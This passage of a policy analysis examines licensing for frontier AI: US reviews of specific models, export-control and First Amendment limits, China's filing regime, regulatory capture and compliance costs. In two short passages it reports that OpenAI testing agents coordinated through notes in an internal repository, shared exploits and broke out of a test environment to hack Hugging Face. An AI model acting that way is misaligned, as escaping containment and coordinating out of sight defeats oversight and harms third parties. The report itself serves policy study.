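The administration reads the order as letting companies decide when to release a model and making tests and meetings with officials optional. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also describes the order as "stopping short of formal licensing". It warns of weaknesses in a voluntary scheme, such as developers declining to take part or reviews being too short to find the risks.

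The Fable case is weaker evidence for a disguised licence than the critics suggest. Cato concludes from it that companies that refuse the tests will probably face retaliation, but Anthropic had not refused. It had worked with the American government and other testers for weeks before the launch, and it still lost access to its market three days afterwards. The case shows that cooperation did not protect Anthropic, but it is weak evidence of what would happen to a company that refused. No major developer is publicly known to have done so.

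GPT-5.6 is the better example for the critics because OpenAI waited for officials to decide, as it would have under a licence. No known rule barred it from launching on 26 June, but the Commerce Department had just shown that it could take a model off the market in an evening. However, one case does not establish a permanent system, and OpenAI wrote that it didn't want this process to become the long-term default.

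### What the law allows

An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it can't impose a new duty on private companies unless a statute or the Constitution supports it. The government's legal leverage in June came from export control. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before goods, software or technology go abroad or to foreigners inside the United States. It can impose this requirement on a single company by letter, and the Act exempts such decisions from most of the usual procedures for public notice and court review.

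HSF Kramer describes the directive as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. A court might not regard such access as an export, because a Canadian who asks Fable a question receives an answer but never possesses the model. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access, has sued the government over the directive.

Export control is also a poor substitute for a release licence because it is aimed at foreigners. The order kept Fable from Americans only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. The company has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect information on nationality. If it can now tell which users are American, a second order of the same kind would leave the model available to every American, including criminals.

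The First Amendment limits what even a statute could do. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, or stopping speech before it happens. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. But it has tolerated some licensing of speech under strict conditions. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state law that banned showing a film without a board's approval. The Court required such a board to either grant a licence or go to court within a short, fixed time. The board then had to prove its case, and the judge had to rule promptly.

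Courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that export licensing of encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules. Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech. Unlike source code, a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read. In 2025, at an early stage of a case, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

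A licence based on tests of hacking ability would be easier to defend in court than one based on a model's opinions. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld a ban on posting code that unlocked DVDs because the ban targeted what the code did. But if the *Freedman* conditions applied to AI, they would limit how long the government could keep a model off the market while deciding on an application. Congress would probably have to set a short deadline and give developers quick access to a judge.

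The main parties to this dispute agree that Congress should act. The Center for American Progress would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and judicial review. Cato opposes drug-style approval but prefers a statutory regime to the present one. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts. OpenAI asked for a repeatable process for future models.

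### What the episode shows about sudden gains

The government reacted to Mythos quickly by its own standards. The order came 56 days after Anthropic announced the model, and the framework was ready after about 118 days. If hacking ability doubles every 120 days, it roughly doubled in that time, and both Anthropic and OpenAI released new models before the rules existed. Stopping a model took much less time than writing rules, as the Commerce Department acted against Fable within three days of its release.

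The alarm in April also depended on Anthropic, which found Mythos's new ability, announced it and held the model back. The US government can't count on such help in future, because a developer might miss a similar jump in ability or keep quiet about it.

The government set its threshold after the capability had appeared. In June it had no finished definition of a covered model, so it used "Mythos-like" capability as the standard for GPT-5.6. Comparing new models with the last alarming one can catch the second model with a dangerous ability but not the first, which matters most in a sudden capability gain. The order's tests cover only hacking, so a model that suddenly became able to help an amateur make a pathogen could score below the threshold. The August framework refers more broadly to national security and may include such a model.

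The published findings do not show that either delay prevented serious harm. Fable's problem was a flaw in its safeguards, and Anthropic concluded that the flaw exposed no ability that weaker models lacked. Weeks of testing by the company, two governments and private organisations had not prevented the dispute, which began with work by outside researchers. This gives some support to the view that use reveals problems that tests miss. The government has published no findings on GPT-5.6. In OpenAI's own tests, the model could find flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and produce parts of an attack, but it didn't complete a full attack without human help.

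Meanwhile, a more serious problem was developing inside OpenAI. Nolan relays an account by the company's researchers that traces July's attack on Hugging Face to early May, when agents testing an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The agents later used the repository to share partial exploits and divide up work. The June restrictions on GPT-5.6 limited which customers could use that model and did not cover agents already running on OpenAI's own computers.

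The delays were short but harmful. Fable's users lost it for 19 days, and when it returned it blocked more of their ordinary coding requests. The American organisations that used Mythos 5 to defend their networks went without it for two weeks, and foreign partners waited longer. GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days late. OpenAI pointed out that defenders were among those who had to wait, so the delay harmed security as well as sales. HSF Kramer now advises companies that depend on American AI to plan for suddenly losing it. Nobody has published an estimate of the total harm.

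Nobody outside the process can work out the benefit either. They would need to know how many models officials examined, which dangers they found, and how often they held back a harmless model. The tests are classified and the framework is private, so even a developer may not know what it has to fix. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could train models to pass them and attackers might learn from them. But those reasons don't apply to the review's deadline, the general grounds for objecting to a model, or the appeal procedure.

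### China's filing system

China's review does test for opinions. In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities.

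Formally, this is a registration requirement. The Interim Measures rely on filing rules from 2022 that give a provider ten working days after launch to submit its papers. Officials then have 30 working days to issue a filing number if the papers are complete. In practice, filing became an approval process because officials began testing the models and companies waited for clearance before opening them to the public. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but didn't open it to everyone until 31 August, when the first group of companies received clearance.

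Chinese agencies have a legal reason to call this a filing. Under the Administrative Licensing Law, ministries can't create a licence through their own rules. By using a filing, the CAC got much of the effect of a licence without the higher-level legislation that a formal one would need. American officials did something similar with GPT-5.6.

The Chinese criteria are much more public than the American ones. A technical standard of February 2024 lists 31 risks, ranging from subversion of state power to discrimination and breaches of privacy. The provider prepares at least 2,000 test questions and checks the answers to at least 1,000 of them, and 90% of those answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions that it ought to answer. Without the 5% limit, a company could pass with a chatbot that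 refused to discuss anything sensitive. The standard also sets rules for training data, including a manual check of at least 4,000 items, of which 96% must be acceptable.

The CAC announced that 302 services had completed the process by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year, or nearly one every working day. Another 105 products that used an already registered model went through a simpler local procedure. Individual reviews can be slow despite the 30-day rule. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company's model had failed its first review for unclear reasons and passed its second, and that the whole process took months.

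These figures show that a government can examine hundreds of AI products a year before launch. They are weaker evidence that licensing can detect a jump in dangerous abilities, because none of the 31 risks concerns a model's skill at breaking into networks or designing weapons. A Chinese equivalent of Mythos could pass if it gave acceptable answers about politics. Under the standard, providers also repeat the assessment themselves after an important update, so a much stronger version might be released without a new official test.

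The Interim Measures apply to public services, so a company need not file a model that it uses only internally. Filing also does little to control models with published weights. A Chinese developer may need clearance to run a chatbot in Beijing, but anyone abroad who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards that the assessors tested.

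## Regulatory capture and the entrenchment of incumbents

Officials who can hold back a dangerous model can also hold back a harmless one to help a competitor. Licensing may also favour large developers without anyone intending it, because they can more easily afford the tests and lawyers. Either problem can occur without the other, though critics of licensing often treat them as one.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator is steered towards the interests of the companies it regulates, or of another narrow group. Entrenchment occurs when established firms are protected from competitors, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose the whole AI industry persuades the licensing authority to drop its tests for biological weapons risks. The industry has captured the authority, but newcomers gain as much as an established firm like Northfield. If honest officials instead insist on tests that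 cost $75 million, and only Northfield can afford them, the rule entrenches Northfield even though nobody has captured the authority. Stricter ethics rules for officials would not help in that case.

### How an industry captures its regulator

*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, gave the classic account of regulatory capture. Only a government can forbid a company to enter a market, so established firms have good reason to seek rules that keep competitors out, and politicians supply those rules in return for votes and money. The firms often succeed because they are few and each has a lot at stake, while the losses are spread over many customers. If a rule lets four AI companies charge an extra $1 billion a year between them, each gains $250 million and can spend millions on lobbying. If they have 200 million customers, each customer loses $5 a year,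 which is too little for most to bother writing to a senator.

This theory makes it easy to suspect capture whenever a company supports a rule that would bind it. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard of proof in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone who alleges capture has to say what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry's deliberate efforts helped cause the shift. Sam Altman's call for a licensing agency in 2023 doesn't prove capture by this standard. It shows what one company asked for, but Congress never created the agency, and the head of RAND, which sells no AI models, had asked for licensing a month earlier.

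AI regulation is nonetheless prone to capture. The law article *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points to fast innovation, companies that know far more than their regulators, and the concentration of resources in a few firms. Officials who recognise their own ignorance look for experts, many of whom work for the companies.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), interviewed AI policy specialists about how this influence works. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with Americans, and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The specialists mentioned these channels most often.

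| Channel | Interviews out of 17 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Warning that regulation would lose a race with China; offering a company's own safety policy as the model for a law |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners, trade associations |
| Academic influence | 10 | Funding laboratories; supplying computing power that universities lack |
| Control of information | 9 | Withholding details of models and training data; publicising favourable uses |
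| Status | 7 | Officials defer to engineers and enjoy the company of famous executives |
| Media | 7 | Shaping coverage that policymakers read |

The counts measure how often specialists thought a channel important, not how much it changed policy. Most interviewees did not believe that companies had captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that companies would get weak rules or none, which is the opposite of what Stigler's theory predicts. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of them thought companies were not yet doing this because they had not found a way to make money from AI, but the leading developers now have large businesses to protect.

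A former congressional staffer described a subtler possibility, in which a large company such as Northfield gets its existing practices written into law. If the licensing authority copied Northfield's testing programme into its requirements, Northfield would have almost nothing new to pay for, while every competitor would have to build the same programme from scratch. The same requirements could also be too weak to protect the public, since Northfield designed the programme.

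### Permission as a reward or a punishment

Narrow groups outside the AI industry can also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers, banks and media companies, all of which have political influence. An authority that Congress created to check whether models help with biological weapons could come under pressure to hold back models that give good legal advice.

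Politicians can also use the licensing authority for their own ends. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) calls this the inverse of capture, with the regulator itself as the threat, and says that proposals for AI governance rarely address it. Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug regulation works partly because companies depend on the regulator for their next approval. A president could exploit the same dependence for other purposes. While Northfield waits for permission to release N-5, it has a reason not to sue the government, criticise the president or turn down a military contract. This is true even if officials never refuse a licence, and if they do decide to punish Northfield, a slow review is harder to challenge than a refusal.

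Castro argued in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that technical decisions inevitably become political once companies need permission. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published the piece in May 2026. His example was Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which he said would have gone very differently if the government could easily have held up the company's commercial models. In June the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models offline, though it gave a security reason.

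The Center for American Progress imagines worse uses of the unpublished American framework. The administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. It could hold back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested, or secretly demand changes to what a model says. These cases are hypothetical, and the Center, a progressive organisation that distrusts the administration, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the libertarian Cato Institute has similar fears, and considers retaliation especially likely against a product that people use to express themselves.

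By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the public evidence from 2026 doesn't prove political misuse. Because the government has not published its criteria, nobody outside the process can show that a decision departed from them, and the government can't easily prove that no misuse occurred.

### Remedies for capture

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework, as outlined by Senator Blumenthal's office, includes conflict-of-interest rules for officials that are meant to address capture and the "revolving door" between agencies and the companies they oversee. One specialist told Wei and colleagues that industry would be eager to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules. Congress could bar officials from owning shares in AI companies and from joining one for some years after leaving government. These restrictions would make hiring harder, because few people both understand frontier models and have no wish to work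 for a developer. They also wouldn't stop a president from pressuring the staff.

Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, studied the votes of more than 1,500 people at 110 meetings of FDA advisory committees. Members with financial conflicts were 18% more likely than others to vote for a new medical device, but no more likely to vote for a new drug. The difference for devices came from members with ties to the applicant's competitors, probably because a first approval makes the next one easier. A rule that covered only ties to the applicant would miss these conflicts. An AI company working on its own version of N-5 could want N-5 approved for the same reason.

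Published criteria limit favouritism because companies and journalists can compare each decision with the rule. Such criteria can also save time. An early version of Stern's device study, *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that approval times for later applicants fell by about 40% once the FDA clarified what an application should contain. The Cato Institute wants any restriction on a model to come with public reasons and a chance for scientists to criticise them. But criteria work best for known dangers. After a sudden jump in capabilities, officials may need to act on a danger that no published rule describes, so they would need more discretion when a biased decision could do the most damage.

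Judicial review lets a company challenge a refusal in court. The Center for American Progress would also let Congress override the executive. Courts are less useful against lenient approvals. A refused developer has money, lawyers and an obvious loss, whereas people who might suffer from a wrongly approved model usually can't show harm until it happens. If officials expect lawsuits only when they refuse, they have another reason to approve.

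A fixed deadline prevents officials from punishing a company by leaving its application undecided. American drug regulation provides evidence of deadlines' other effects. In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug makers, and in return the agency committed to deciding most applications on time. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied when the FDA approved 1,034 new drugs between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline for priority drugs, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. Before the deadlines, approval had been less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth.

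It is disputed whether the hurry to meet deadlines made drugs less safe. In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported that drugs approved near a deadline later had more safety problems, but the FDA found errors in their data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures. Of the 88 drugs that the FDA approved close to a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% later received its most severe warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. The original figures were 14% and 3%. The corrected percentages represent roughly 13 and 11 drugs, so a few errors could matter a great deal.

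The 2012 study used 337 drugs and found that approval in the two months before a deadline multiplied the odds of a new severe warning by 3.27 and the odds of a safety withdrawal by 6.92. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that the data still contained clear errors and the analysis omitted obvious alternative explanations. After correcting for both, they found no robust or statistically significant link between approval near a deadline and later safety problems. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so his agency's reputation was at stake.

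AI reviewers would probably also rush before a deadline if missing it lost the authority money or embarrassed it. The effect of such a rush on drug safety is too uncertain to apply to AI, particularly as the drug deadlines ran from six to 12 months and the American AI reviews of 2026 lasted up to 30 days. In 2008, fees from drug companies paid for about half of the $680 million that the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs. An AI authority that similarly depended on fees from three or four developers would find it hard to ignore their complaints about speed, so Congress might do better to fund it from general taxation.

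Outside evaluators can give officials information that doesn't come from the applicant. But *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) cites economic theory showing that an industry can capture auditors too, and that oversight may then be weaker than if there were no auditors. An auditor that Northfield chooses and pays will want to be hired again next year. The FRONTIER Act would counter this by letting the government withdraw an auditor's licence, though this would often happen only after a model had proved unsafe. Having the authority assign the evaluator and pay it from a common fund would be safer.

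These measures do not address the influence that companies have before an authority exists. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend independent funding for AI research, more technical experts in government and better access for civil society. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* draws on campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries and calls for binding rules on contacts between companies and officials. The Blumenthal–Hawley outline suggests letting state attorneys general enforce the law alongside the federal body, so that a company would have to win over many authorities instead of one.

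### What a fixed cost does to small and large developers

Part of the cost of a licence is the same for every applicant, so it takes a larger share of a smaller developer's annual budget. Nobody knows what that fixed cost would be for a frontier AI licence, but there are figures for complying with other rules. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) cites an estimate that companies spend up to $35,000 a year on complying with the EU's AI Act, before certification. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, gives average costs of $24 million for getting a moderate-risk medical device through the FDA and $75 million for a high-risk one.

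The next table applies these three amounts to invented developers.

| Developer | Annual budget | $35,000 rule | $24 million rule | $75 million rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small company | $20 million | 0.2% | 120% | 375% |
| Challenger | $500 million | 0.007% | 4.8% | 15% |
| Northfield | $10 billion | 0.0004% | 0.24% | 0.75% |

The cheapest rule hardly affects anyone. The most expensive costs Northfield less than 1% of its budget but would force the small company to close. The challenger could afford one licence, but licences for five releases in a year would take 75% of its budget, compared with 3.75% of Northfield's.

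*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that thresholds often exempt companies to protect innovation, citing S.B. 1047, the vetoed California bill, which set the threshold at $100 million in training costs. Under such a rule the small company pays nothing, but a challenger that trains a model for $150 million still pays the full $75 million.

The threshold also creates a sudden jump in cost. A training run that costs $99 million needs no licence, while one that costs $101 million does, which brings the total to $176 million. A growing company would have a strong reason to stay just below the threshold or to wait until it could afford a much larger model. Northfield crossed the threshold long ago. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes requirements that rise with capability, along with grants, free compliance software and supervised trial schemes for start-ups. These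 would make the jump smaller, but someone would still have to pay for the testing if it really costs $75 million for a $101 million model.

A threshold set in arithmetic operations can also come to cover smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a training run at the threshold costs $100 million today and the price of computing halves every two years. After four years the same run costs $25 million, and a $75 million licence rises from 43% of the total cost to 75%. The authority could raise the threshold to exempt these companies, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they allow equally capable models to be trained with fewer operations. If dangerous models become cheap to train, no threshold can cover all of them and still exempt small developers.

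Delay also hurts small companies by using up their cash. A 30-day wait costs Northfield more sales than it costs a start-up, but a start-up with six months of cash loses a sixth of the time it has left.

### Evidence from medical devices and privacy law

The final version of Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) compares the first high-risk medical device of each type with the next, using devices approved in the United States from 1977 to 2007. The first spent 7.2 months, or 34%, longer in the approval process. Stern estimates that such a delay costs at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a high-risk device to market. Small firms were less likely to be first, as one would expect if they can't afford the wait.

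The delay seems to have arisen because nobody had settled what an application in a new category should contain, not because the technology was new. The FDA first approved an implantable defibrillator in 1984. When later versions went into new legal categories, the first device in each category still took longer to approve, though officials already understood how defibrillators worked. For drugs, by contrast, an earlier study found that the first in a market took slightly over a week less to approve than the second.

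Frontier AI resembles devices more than drugs in this respect, because the models are varied and the requirements unsettled. The first model with a new dangerous ability would probably wait longest, while officials worked out what to ask for. This would slow the leader and help those behind, the opposite of what critics of licensing usually expect. But only a company that could afford the wait would choose to lead. The size of the delay doesn't carry over from devices, since a 34% increase in a 30-day review is only about ten days.

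Rogers compared types of medical device for which the FDA relaxed its rules with similar types whose rules stayed the same. When devices moved from the strictest class to the middle one, entry rose tenfold among companies with no previously approved device and fourfold among companies with approved devices of other types. Moving devices from the middle class to the lightest tripled entry by new companies and lowered the price of procedures that used the devices by 25%. Small and inexperienced firms increased their innovation most.

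This is strong evidence that requiring approval can keep newcomers out, and Rogers also found no significant rise in injuries. But the evidence covers familiar devices, such as soft contact lenses and ventilator tubing, for which officials had years of safety records. Nobody has such a record for a model whose capabilities have just jumped. Approval also accounts for a larger share of the cost of a new contact lens than of a model that takes $1 billion to train.

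Harm fell when devices moved to the lightest class. Rogers attributes this to the threat of lawsuits, because FDA approval had protected manufacturers from some claims and the move ended that protection. The improvement was greatest among large firms, which can't escape damages through bankruptcy. This fits Shavell's theory and suggests that an AI licence should not protect its holder from liability. If it did, a captured authority could leave the public worse off than having no authority, because its approval of an unsafe model would also block later lawsuits. But the finding gives little reason to think that liability would prevent a catastrophe that would bankrupt even the largest developer.

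Keeping some products off the market can still be worthwhile. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared medical device testing in the United States with testing under the European Union's looser rules. They found signs that the stricter American tests gave buyers valuable information. In their model, American policy was indistinguishable from the policy that maximised total benefit to society, while Europe could have gained from more testing. An AI licence that reduced competition might likewise be worth having if its tests produced information that nobody would otherwise have.

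Privacy law offers a way to test whether regulation entrenches incumbents even without licensing. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018 and restricted how websites use personal data. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside companies supplied more than 27,000 leading websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement began, the sites' use of these suppliers for EU residents fell by 15%. The sites mostly kept the biggest suppliers, particularly those belonging to Google and Facebook, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Across all suppliers, both changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, but they lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely.

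In a separate study, *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose. Even websites for audiences outside the EU cut their connections to suppliers.

The GDPR's lesson for AI is more about customers than developers. A hospital or bank that fears trouble with regulators may choose the best-known AI company, even if a smaller one holds the same licence. But a licence could also reassure customers about an unknown company, which the GDPR had no way of doing. The data show that a rise in concentration can appear within a week and then fade, so an early increase after an AI law would not prove lasting harm.

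### The critics' case and the replies

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2023 that licensing would concentrate the AI market and make society less resilient, because many products would depend on the same few models and share their flaws. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, warned the same year that restricting who may develop powerful models would give a few companies and governments too much power over everyone else. He preferred to regulate how people use AI. The Cato Institute expects a vetting agency to lead to regulatory capture, political interference and legal uncertainty.

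Castro adds that foreign developers would escape most of the burden and that American laboratories would compete "less on technical merit and more on regulatory positioning". He points out that the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. That timeline is a fair warning about agencies in general, but a poor estimate for AI, where the delays in 2026 lasted days or weeks.

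Supporters of licensing usually reply that training costs already keep nearly everyone out. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, that each does so once or twice a year, and that compliance would be a small part of the cost of development. A rule based on computation would exempt the rest of the industry. One specialist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that the idea of regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs".

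This reply answers the concern about universities and start-ups that build products on other companies' models, but it is less convincing about companies that might one day challenge the leaders. Losing one competitor matters more in a market of four firms than in a market of a hundred. Developers also release improved versions more often than they begin new training runs, so an approval for each version would cost more than assumed above. The high training costs that make a licence look harmless to competition could also fall. Carpenter and Ezell note that better algorithms, or cheap changes to existing models, could let many smaller organisations build powerful systems, and that these organisations would struggle with strict reporting.

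A threshold also does not address Howard's or Castro's concerns about political power. An authority that oversees only four companies has just as much power over each of them as one that oversees many, and perhaps more, because it can give each company more attention.

Competition also conflicts with effective oversight. Incumbents would be less entrenched in a market with fifty frontier developers, but officials would find it much harder to inspect them all. If there were only three, officials could inspect every one, but they would have few places outside those companies to find experts and would find it very hard to revoke a licence on which a large part of the economy relied.

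### How the costs change with the speed of progress

If capability rises gradually, entrenchment builds up over many releases. Suppose each round of reviews leads 3% of the remaining challengers to give up. After ten rounds, 26% have given up, though no single decision looked important. Northfield also learns how to get through the process, and Rogers' results suggest that such skill stays inside the firms that acquire it. If Northfield's first review takes 90 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, its seventh takes 48 days, while a newcomer still waits 90. If capability doubles every 120 days, the extra 42 days put the newcomer behind in capability by a factor of 1.27.

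Ordinary capture also has time to develop when capabilities improve gradually, as officials and company staff get to know one another and move between the authority and the companies. But a long series of similar decisions makes capture easier to detect. Researchers could compare how long the authority took to review each company's models and how often it refused them, which would bring them closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for showing capture. Courts and voters would also have time to respond to any capture the researchers found.

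After a sudden jump in capability, one licensing decision may matter more than all the earlier ones. Suppose Northfield and a rival, Eastmere, finish equally powerful models in the same week, and officials clear Northfield's immediately but hold Eastmere's for three months. Eastmere loses customers, and some may never come back. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* cites economic work showing that firms gain market power over customers who would find it costly to switch. But Eastmere's researchers can still use the model during the delay, because a release licence restricts only its release.

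Requiring a licence for internal deployment makes delays more harmful, because they then hold back research as well. In the earlier example of AI that improves AI software, with r = 2, the first three doublings take 6, 4.2 and 3 months. If Eastmere starts three months late, it finishes its second doubling as Northfield finishes its third. About five months later, Northfield finishes its seventh, while Eastmere has completed only four and is behind by a factor of about seven. If every doubling took six months, the same delay would keep Eastmere behind by a constant factor of 1.4. The example ignores copying and theft, which would help Eastmere catch up. It still shows why a licence for internal deployment, which prevents more kinds of harm than a licence for release, is also more dangerous in the hands of a biased official.

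A sudden jump also makes officials more dependent on the developer. Northfield will know more about N-5 than anyone else, and may be the only source of information about what the model did in training. It can suggest which tests matter, describe a failure as minor and explain why the model is ready. Officials might follow this advice without any lobbying or corruption, because they had no other. In the earlier cost-benefit example, if they approved half of the dangerous models they would otherwise have stopped after a visible jump, the benefit of the licence would fall from 1.6 to 0.8. That would still exceed its cost of 0.5, but this cost excludes any damage done if the same decision also settled which company would lead.

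## Designs meant to work on either path

In the hypothetical cost-benefit example, a release licence was worth its cost only if capability jumped and the model reached the review before doing harm. If gains were gradual, the licence cost slightly more than it saved. If capability jumped and the model did harm while still inside the developer, the licence did almost nothing. Other measures could replace the licence or fill these gaps, and they can be tested against the same three cases.

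### Supervising the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should apply to the companies that build the most powerful AI, whatever models they are building, because definitions based on models go out of date too fast. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained to reason before answering, which beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. The model almost certainly fell outside the definition in S.B. 1047, the vetoed California bill.

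Applied to Northfield, their approach would work like this:

1. The law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one.
2. At regular intervals, Northfield reports whether it has found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any system it is training, storing or using, and how it looked for them.
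3. Between reports, Northfield discloses any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial extra risk of severe harm.
4. Legislators can add stronger duties, such as a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or outside auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest version would resemble nuclear regulation, with operating licences and constant inspection.

Ball and Ramakrishnan don't choose among the duties in the last step, and say that they may disagree about them.

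When gains are gradual, this approach avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. If Northfield improved N-4 by 3% a week, no single update would look important, but after a year N-4 would be more than four times as capable. Regular reports would show the change, while a model licence might never apply. If a sudden jump appears at release, officials learn of it but can't stop the release unless the law also gives them a veto.

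Supervision adds most when the jump happens inside the developer, because the reports cover systems that are still in training. They can also cover dangers that no test of a single model would reveal, such as a spy stealing a training method, or a capable agent with little knowledge of biology working with a weaker model that has a lot.

The main objection is that supervision needs continuous access. If Northfield reports every 90 days and capability doubles every 120, then just before the next report capability can be 1.68 times the level officials last saw. The duty to disclose major decisions helps only if Northfield recognises them as major, and Anthropic admitted that it hadn't known how risky the early versions of Mythos were when its staff began using them. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves think that a widely used system needs continuous monitoring, because a failure in a company's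 procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight.

Continuous access would therefore mean officials working inside the company. By one count, the United States has only five to ten frontier developers, so a team of 30 at each would need at most 300 people. It would be hard to find 300 people with the right skills who will accept a government salary, and to keep them independent of the engineers they see every day.

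A spending threshold also misses developers that spend less. Northfield could try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators have long experience treating such groups as one company. It would be much harder to deal with dangerous abilities that spread to hundreds of smaller firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to that beyond heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

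A proposed California ballot initiative would in effect license AI developers but let them expand their systems' capabilities unless a commission intervened. According to the California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026), the commission's seven appointed experts would review companies' safety plans, and companies would have to notify the commission before an expansion. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office adds that the commission could revoke a company's annual certification and, in limited circumstances, delay an expansion.

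### Transparency laws in three states

California, New York and Illinois have enacted a weaker form of developer regulation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one template. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents.

Illinois went furthest, with a law its governor signed on 6 July 2026. Developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that the law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits begin a year later. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with Northfield's $10 billion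 budget, $3 million is 0.03% of a year's spending.

The early evidence is mostly about what the laws cover rather than whether companies obey them. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, but California officials said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in S.B. 53 (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A developer can therefore comply fully with the law without reporting a serious containment failure to the state.

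European law has a similar gap. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), notes that the Act counts an incident as serious only if it leads to harm such as a death, an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious damage to property. Of the categories in the definition, only damage to property or the environment could plausibly fit the Hugging Face breach. Rules like this leave out the near misses that would warn officials of a jump in capabilities. LawAI has since called for mandatory incident reports backed by a power to investigate.

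Employees could fill part of the gap, but Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality* that S.B. 53's special protection for whistleblowers covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing catastrophic risks. An engineer without those duties would not have that protection, yet might be the first to notice that a model in training had become much stronger.

The argument for these laws is that they produce evidence with little burden. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) warns that acting early may entrench bad rules and acting late may leave the public exposed, and it presents S.B. 53 as a way to learn more before choosing. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also considers transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This approach makes sense when gains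 are gradual, because this year's reports help officials judge next year's models. If a sudden jump in capability appears at release, disclosure informs the public at about the same time as it is exposed to the danger. If the jump occurs while the developer is still using the model internally, the quarterly summaries of internal risks that California and New York require may arrive up to three months late.

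### Certification in exchange for legal protection

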